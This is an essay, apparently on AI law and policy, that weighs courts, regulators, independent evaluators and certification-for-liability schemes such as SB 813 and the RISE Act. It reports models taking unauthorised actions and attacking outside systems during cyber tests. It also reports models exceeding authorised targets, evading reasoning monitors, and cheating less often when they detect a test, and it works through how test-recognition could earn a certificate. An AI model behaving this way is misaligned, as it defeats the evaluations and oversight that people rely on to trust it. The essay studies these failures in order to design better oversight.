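The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla* happened in April 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, whose text often drifted off subject within a page. The jury gave its verdict six years and three months later, the trial judge took another six months to uphold it, and an appeal could add years. If a case over an agent released today took as long, the court would be judging it in 2033.

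The federal road safety agency was quicker, but not by as much as Scherer's comparison suggests. It opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen checks that drivers were paying attention. The recall came 20 months before the verdict but more than four and a half years after the crash.

The case supports Scherer's praise of courts as fact-finders. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but the claimants' expert recovered it from the car's computer, and the jury saw it. A regulator with many other investigations might not have pursued the data from one car as persistently.

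Some cases move faster. Jake Moffatt won a decision against Air Canada about 15 months after buying his tickets, and California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Cases tend to be slowest when they involve serious injury, disputed technical evidence and a rich defendant, and those are also the cases other developers are most likely to learn from.

### What a regulator must be able to find out

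To decide whether a harm was foreseeable, a regulator has to know what the developer knew and could have discovered. Judging a system's goals requires knowing what the developer wanted, what the training rewarded and what the system does as a result.

| What the regulator needs | What it can then judge |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | Whether a reasonable test would have revealed the fault |
| Access to models and records | What the developer knew, and what its training rewarded |
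| Its own tests | What the system tends to do in situations the developer didn't try |
| Incident reports from the whole industry | Which kinds of harm a careful developer should now expect |
| Independence | Whether the developer was careless, even if the answer is unwelcome |

If the agent in the stove case had lit an oven twice in the developer's simulations, and an engineer had marked both runs as glitches, the records of those runs would be strong evidence that the fire was foreseeable. Without them, the regulator would have only the developer's claim that nobody had imagined such a fire.

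A company's account of its own systems may also be wrong by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude might have reached the internet during a security test, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission only while collecting records to share with METR, the AI evaluation organisation, and then found a fourth incident, from January. It went on to scan about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. The outside request seems to have exposed the mistake before METR read anything.

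Companies can also leave facts out of their reports. Cruise's first report to federal regulators didn't mention that its taxi had dragged the pedestrian. A regulator that can demand the video doesn't have to rely on the company's report.

Tests by a public body can also find problems, but they can be dangerous themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute published a report in August and no longer leaves the internet connected as standard. A regulator that tests dangerous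 systems needs outside oversight and the same containment it would demand of a developer.

Incident reports are most useful when one office receives them all. Suppose 30 small companies each see a home agent leave a burner on once. Each company might reasonably attribute this to bad luck, but an office with all 30 reports could not. The office could warn the industry, and after that no developer could call a fire caused this way unforeseeable. SB 53 partly meets this need by requiring the state to publish an anonymised summary of reports every year from 2027. But it covers only frontier developers and very serious incidents, so the summary would not include a burner left on.

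A regulator has to be independent of politicians as well as companies. Scherer notes that Congress can protect an agency's leaders by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. FTC commissioners had that protection by law, but President Trump fired the two Democratic ones in March 2025. Democratic senators criticised the firings and questioned the remaining Republican leaders about their independence at a hearing in April 2026 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

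In its AI investigation, the FTC has confirmed sending demands for testimony to people at other AI companies but has named only Anthropic, which had already warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. In June the administration had also used export controls to restrict Anthropic's latest models. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members demanded to know why, and whether rival companies should expect the same. Both actions may have been justified, but when the president can fire an agency's leaders at will, outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from a political one, and a developer has less reason to confide in the agency.

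### What METR could and could not establish

Outside experts can supply some of the knowledge that governments lack. METR, for example, has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's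 methods would have detected a higher risk.

Outsiders need to know how good a safety test is to judge what a pass means. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the test raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6% if the test catches 95% of dangerous models, but only to about 4.5% if it catches 60%. The developer can truthfully say that the model passed in either case, so outsiders can't tell the two cases apart from that claim alone.

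Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they did not examine the models or the training records, they could find weaknesses in the report's argument but could not establish what the models were inclined to do.

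METR got much more access, including extensive private data, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Even with this access, METR could interpret much of the redacted evidence in several plausible ways.

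In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets such thresholds itself, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

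The public could therefore read only part of the assessment that drew on extensive evidence, although it could read all of the review that drew on little. A public regulator could gather more evidence and disclose more of what it found. It could demand evidence by law and keep trade secrets confidential only when it judged them to be real.

A regulator could act on what it found. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which dealt with the February report, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but no law required Anthropic to respond. Participation in such assessments is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but a company that expected a bad result could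 have declined.

In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

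The strongest objection to relying on METR for oversight is that it lacks legal authority. Anthropic could end METR's access at short notice, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's social ties are a weaker objection, since it has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Governments should still use METR's expertise, perhaps by paying it and its competitors to work under a regulator's legal powers. The EU AI Office can already appoint independent experts in this way.

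### Other ways to divide the work

Scherer would give most of the detailed regulatory work to one expert agency. Polycentric regulation instead divides the work among many public and private bodies that check one another, with none in charge of everything. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that such arrangements often managed fisheries and water supplies well. AI already has a similar arrangement, which includes California, the FTC, the EU AI Office, the courts, insurers and METR.

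The main advantage is that a fault missed by one body may be caught by another. If five bodies each have a 30% chance of noticing it, and they work independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

But if all five read the same report from the developer, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance could be little better than 30%. Polycentric regulation therefore needs bodies with their own evidence, not just many bodies. It also leaves gaps when each body assumes that another is responsible. For example, a product safety office, a housing department and an AI regulator could easily each leave a home agent that can light a stove to the others.

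Another option is to regulate AI as a technology, with one law or body for all its uses. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a modest version, a commission that would mainly advise other agencies so that the road safety, aviation and medical regulators wouldn't each have to hire the same scarce experts. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses had already argued in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) that "technology" is usually a poor target for regulation. People want protection from fires and bad diagnoses, whatever causes them, and a law that names a technology soon covers the wrong things.

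Bennett Moses is right about most uses of AI. A burn from a stove is just as harmful if a faulty timer caused it, so the people who know about stoves should write the rule. Frontier models are different because some of their dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use, as Hugging Face discovered. It makes sense for one body to regulate the training and testing of those models and to lend its engineers to the other regulators.

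In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), the tort scholar Catherine Sharkey suggests relying on the courts first. She treats tort law as a transitional regime that deters carelessness and brings information to light until regulators know enough to write good rules. Her model is medicine, where lawsuits have exposed dangers that the FDA didn't know about when it approved a product. She expects the FDA to shift effort from approving adaptive AI devices beforehand to monitoring them in use, and wants product liability to fill the gap during that shift.

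This has a large practical advantage over the other proposals because it doesn't require Congress to act. It also makes good use of the courts' power to obtain documents. Unlike any single jury, a regulator could read the evidence from a hundred lawsuits and see which harms were common and which were rare.

The transition can be slow and produce little information. Six years is a long time to wait for a first verdict when developers release new models every few months, and no lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Defendants can also pay to settle and keep evidence from the public. A trial in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies might have revealed what the company knew about the risk to teenagers, but the parties settled first.

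## Would certification in exchange for limited liability work?

Scherer's 2016 article proposes dividing the regulation of AI among Congress, a new agency and the courts. The agency would certify AI systems as safe, but developers could choose whether to apply. Developers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, while developers of uncertified systems would face strict liability. This could work for a machine with a narrow job, such as heating a flat, but it would work much less well for a general-purpose model that can tell when someone is testing it.

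### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act would be meant to make AI safe, secure, subject to human control and aligned with human interests. A Board of Governors, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval, would hold public hearings, write the agency's rules and publish the standards for certification. These standards could cover, for example, the risk of physical harm, goal alignment and how people can control the system. The Board would also define "artificial intelligence", but legislators would have to ratify the definition because it determines the scope of the agency's power.

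A developer seeking a certificate would first test its system under the agency's rules. It would then disclose all its source code, its test environments and results, and anything else relevant to safety. Agency staff would run their own tests and could limit the certificate to certain settings or require precautions. For a trained model, the agency would also need the weights, the training data and the rewards.

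If the stove agent had a certificate, the tenant would have to prove that somebody was negligent. If it didn't, the tenant could recover the whole loss from the developer, the landlord or any company that sold the agent, and whoever paid could then sue the others for their shares. Scherer expects this joint liability to make sellers wary of uncertified systems.

The agency would also run a fund from which victims could claim unpaid compensation if a court found negligence involving a certified system but every responsible company was insolvent. If a negligence claim over a certified design succeeded, the agency would publish a report like those that follow air accidents, which would put other developers on notice.

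Courts would decide individual claims and, when necessary, whether the system still matched its certified version. Suppose the agency certified the stove agent on condition that it asked for approval before lighting a burner. The landlord removed that step in November, and the fire happened in January. At a pretrial hearing, the court would find that the agent stopped matching its certified version in November. The landlord would be strictly liable, but the developer would be liable only for negligence. The agency could also withdraw a developer's protection if the developer sold to a distributor without a licence that forbids modifications.

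### What the developer gains and what victims lose

A hypothetical firm's system causes $10 million of harm a year on average. Victims can prove negligence for a fifth of that harm, and certification costs the firm $3 million a year.

| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | $0 | $3 million |
| Compensation the firm pays | $10 million | $2 million |
| Firm's total cost | $10 million | $5 million |
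| Harm left with victims | $0 | $8 million |

The firm saves $5 million by getting the certificate, but victims bear $8 million of uncompensated harm. Scherer argues that the Act would make developers bear the cost of the harm their systems cause, but in this example that is true only for uncertified systems. The fund doesn't cover the victims' harm, because it pays only those who have already proved negligence.

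Certification might still be worthwhile if it made the system safer. If it prevented $6 million of harm a year, society would gain twice what it spent. But the firm would want the certificate even if it prevented nothing. If the harm tripled to $30 million after certification, the firm would pay $3 million for the certificate and $6 million in compensation, which is still less than the $10 million it would pay without the certificate. The Act therefore depends heavily on the quality of the agency's tests.

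The agency could charge certified firms a levy and use it to compensate victims without proof of negligence. If the harm stayed at $10 million, full compensation would bring the firm's total cost to $13 million, so it would not apply for a certificate. If certification reduced the harm to $4 million, the firm's total cost with full compensation would be $7 million, and it would save $3 million by getting certified. Full compensation is therefore compatible with voluntary certification only if certification prevents more harm than it costs.

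A firm with too few assets to pay for a disaster also has little reason to accept the bargain, since strict liability barely threatens such a firm. If it skips certification, its victims can't collect from the fund either, because the fund covers only certified systems. Joint liability helps if a wealthy company sold or operated the system, but not if the firm ran it alone.

### California's SB 813

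California considered a more generous bargain in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have appointed private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

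Supporters argued that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than a traditional agency. The committee warned that certifiers would compete for customers and might lower their standards to attract them. It imagined a company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system but put the cars on the road anyway, and one of them killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer. Scherer's Act would have let them sue both for negligence.

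The bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which contrary evidence could overcome. Claimants in a negligence case must already prove carelessness, so the presumption would have added little. By January 2026 the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions. The business group TechNet, which opposed the bill, complained in the same document that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

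Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers may choose to hire one at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

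A companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered people from conducting audits needed to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance feared they would add to a patchwork of standards.

SB 813 therefore kept the outside audits but dropped the bargain. That protects victims, but it gives developers much less reason to take part. Suppose the firm in the example faces only negligence claims, as many firms do when they sell a service. Without a certificate it expects to pay $2 million, so even complete immunity would not be worth $3 million, and an audit that merely counts as evidence is worth less still. Scherer's bargain attracts firms mainly because the Act would leave them much worse off if they refused it.

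If certification cost only $1 million, the firm would buy immunity and its victims would bear the whole $10 million loss. The idea may still spread. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was asking lawmakers in other states to introduce similar bills.

### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would give developers immunity in return for publishing information. The immunity would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a "model card", which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations, and a "model specification", which includes the instructions meant to set its behaviour and goals. It would also have to explain the known ways the product fails. It could withhold trade secrets only if they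 are unrelated to safety.

Suppose a developer discloses that its tumour-detection program performs badly on unevenly lit images. A doctor misses the warning, the program misses a tumour, and the patient dies. Under Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the family could sue the doctor but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless or worse. Lummis says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and leaves professionals responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

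That is reasonable when the professional can act on the warning. A doctor who is warned about badly lit images can retake them, but can do little with a warning that the program occasionally makes mistakes for unknown reasons. The specification also shows only what the developer wanted or told the model to do, not what the model learned, and no agency would check.

The bill's definition of an "error" is also odd because it includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm. Immunity would therefore cover exactly the errors for which negligence law most clearly holds developers responsible.

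Lummis introduced the bill on 12 June 2025. It was still in committee without a vote in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would instead make it easier to sue AI developers.

### Approval before sale

The FDA can keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown in several phases of trials that the drug is safe and effective. Scherer decided against giving the AI agency this kind of power because it could stifle innovation, but accepted that an approach this strict might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk.

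Suppose a home agent would cause $10 million of harm a year and earn its developer $12 million a year before compensation. Under Scherer's Act, the developer could sell it without a certificate, compensate everyone harmed and keep $2 million. An agency like the FDA might ban it. Scherer's approach is better if money can make up for the harm. It also limits the damage from an agency's mistakes, since a developer can still sell a product that the agency wrongly rejects.

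Compensation means much less if the product might kill thousands of people or bankrupt everyone responsible for it. It makes sense to require approval for the few models that could cause harm on that scale and to offer voluntary certification for the rest. The Senate draft that Stan described in September, with its power to block unsafe models, is closer to the FDA's approach than to Scherer's.

Even if AI systems need approval, legislators must still decide who pays when the agency approves something dangerous. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred a patient's state-law claims over a burst heart catheter, largely because the FDA had approved the device before sale. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection keep her compensation, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Legislators who wanted approval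 for AI would have to choose between these results.

### Can an agency certify a model's goals?

The legal academic John Danaher wrote in an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that an agency may not be able to certify AI systems as safe if they can act in ways their makers didn't anticipate. He still thought Scherer's scheme would probably be better than nothing.

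An agency could certify limits on what a machine can affect. For example, an inspector can check that a stove's power goes off when nobody is in the kitchen, whatever goal the machine is pursuing. Goal alignment is much harder to certify because the evidence comes mainly from how a model behaves in tests, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers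 to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Before the warning, an agency might easily have taken the results as proof of alignment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) found that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

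Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The difference between the two models is large, although the comparison used one unusual task and the researcher calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

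Suppose an agency refuses a certificate to any model that cheats in more than 10% of tests. A model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the agency's tests, its measured rate will be

50% × 7% + 50% × 34% = 20.5%

and it will fail. If it recognises 90% of them, its measured rate will be 9.7% and it will pass, although it will still cheat on 34% of the ordinary tasks that it takes to be real. A model could therefore earn a certificate by becoming better at recognising tests.

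The agency could run each task with and without clues that it was a test, and treat a large difference in behaviour as a reason to refuse certification. It could also examine records of real use. These methods would catch a model like Fable 5.2 on that task, but removing the clues would not help with a model that recognised every test even without them. For now, an agency could honestly certify that a model had passed particular tests or that a product had particular limits, but not that a frontier model's goals were aligned. It should therefore not reduce a developer's liability on the basis of alignment.

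### When does a certificate stop applying?

Scherer suggests a faster procedure for new versions of certified systems, perhaps modelled on the one for generic drugs. The comparison is weak, because a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, whereas developers usually want a new model to behave differently from the old one.

They also release new versions often. OpenAI published system cards on 3 September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, on 7 October for an update described in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and on 17 November for GPT-6.2. That is three in less than eleven weeks, although they cover different models.

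In the earlier example, a certificate reduced the firm's compensation by $8 million a year. At $3 million for each full certification, the firm could afford two a year but not three. If it needed a third, it might give up its certificate or delay an update, even one that made the system safer. If a quick check cost $500,000, the firm could release nine updates a year after the first certification, for a total of $7.5 million. But the quick check would have to detect new faults, or the certificate would soon be little evidence that the updated system was safe.

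The same model can be safer or more dangerous depending on its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants that used the same underlying model. An early variant with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A certificate would therefore have to specify the safeguards as well as the model.

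Outside testing can also be fast enough to be useful. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report before the public release. An agency could reasonably do the same for one kind of risk, though checking every important risk would take longer.

The first version of SB 813 would have required each certifier to say how long its certificates lasted and which updates required a new certificate. The RISE Act would give a developer 30 days after releasing a new version to update its documents. A developer that released a version every five weeks could therefore have outdated documents for 30 of every 35 days and keep its immunity.

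A certificate should lapse when a change gives the system new powers or weakens its safeguards, but not when the developer only tightens a limit. This rule would be fairly easy to apply to the stove agent. Letting it operate an oven would require a new certificate, but shortening the time limit on the burner would not. Changes to a general-purpose model are harder to classify, because training that makes it better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computers.

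An agent's memory also complicates the court's task. If the agent gradually learned from the tenant's habits to ignore a smoke alarm, nobody would have modified it on any particular date. The court could avoid a long argument if the certificate specified what the agent was allowed to learn. The developer would then be liable only for negligence if the agent learned within those bounds, and strictly liable if the bounds failed.

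### Would the testing exemption have covered the 2026 incidents?

Developers have to test a system before they can apply for a certificate, so Scherer would exempt this testing from strict liability if it followed the agency's rules. The rules would confine tests to a closed environment. They might forbid networked computers, robots or other equipment that could affect the physical world, systems above a certain level of computing power, and anything else that could let a test have effects outside that environment.

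Under these rules, the exemption probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models or the attacks on real companies by Anthropic's, because the models reached other people's computers through networks that a closed test would not have had. Hugging Face could then have recovered its losses from OpenAI without proving negligence. Anthropic and the partner that misconfigured its exercises would each have been liable for the full harm to the companies attacked, regardless of what either believed about the internet connection.

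The result would be less clear if a developer had followed every rule and its model had escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The victim would have to prove negligence if the exemption depended on following the rules, but the developer would be strictly liable if the exemption depended on keeping the test contained. The second rule is better because the developer chose to run the test and can insure against an escape, while the victim may not know the test exists.

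A certified model would raise a different problem, because its developer might claim the certificate's protection during further tests. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test that led to the attack. A court should treat a model with reduced safeguards as a departure from the certified version, and the agency could prevent such claims by limiting each certificate to ordinary use.

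Scherer's suggested limit on computing power would no longer work. Every frontier model would exceed a low limit, so its developer could not carry out the tests needed for a certificate. The agency would have to allow powerful models and focus on containing them.

Closed tests are also less informative. An agent that will use the internet once deployed may behave differently in a closed simulation of it, especially if it can recognise the simulation. The agency could require closed tests first, then trials on a few real websites whose owners had agreed to take part. The developer should remain strictly liable for harm to anyone else during those trials, since nobody else agreed to the risk.
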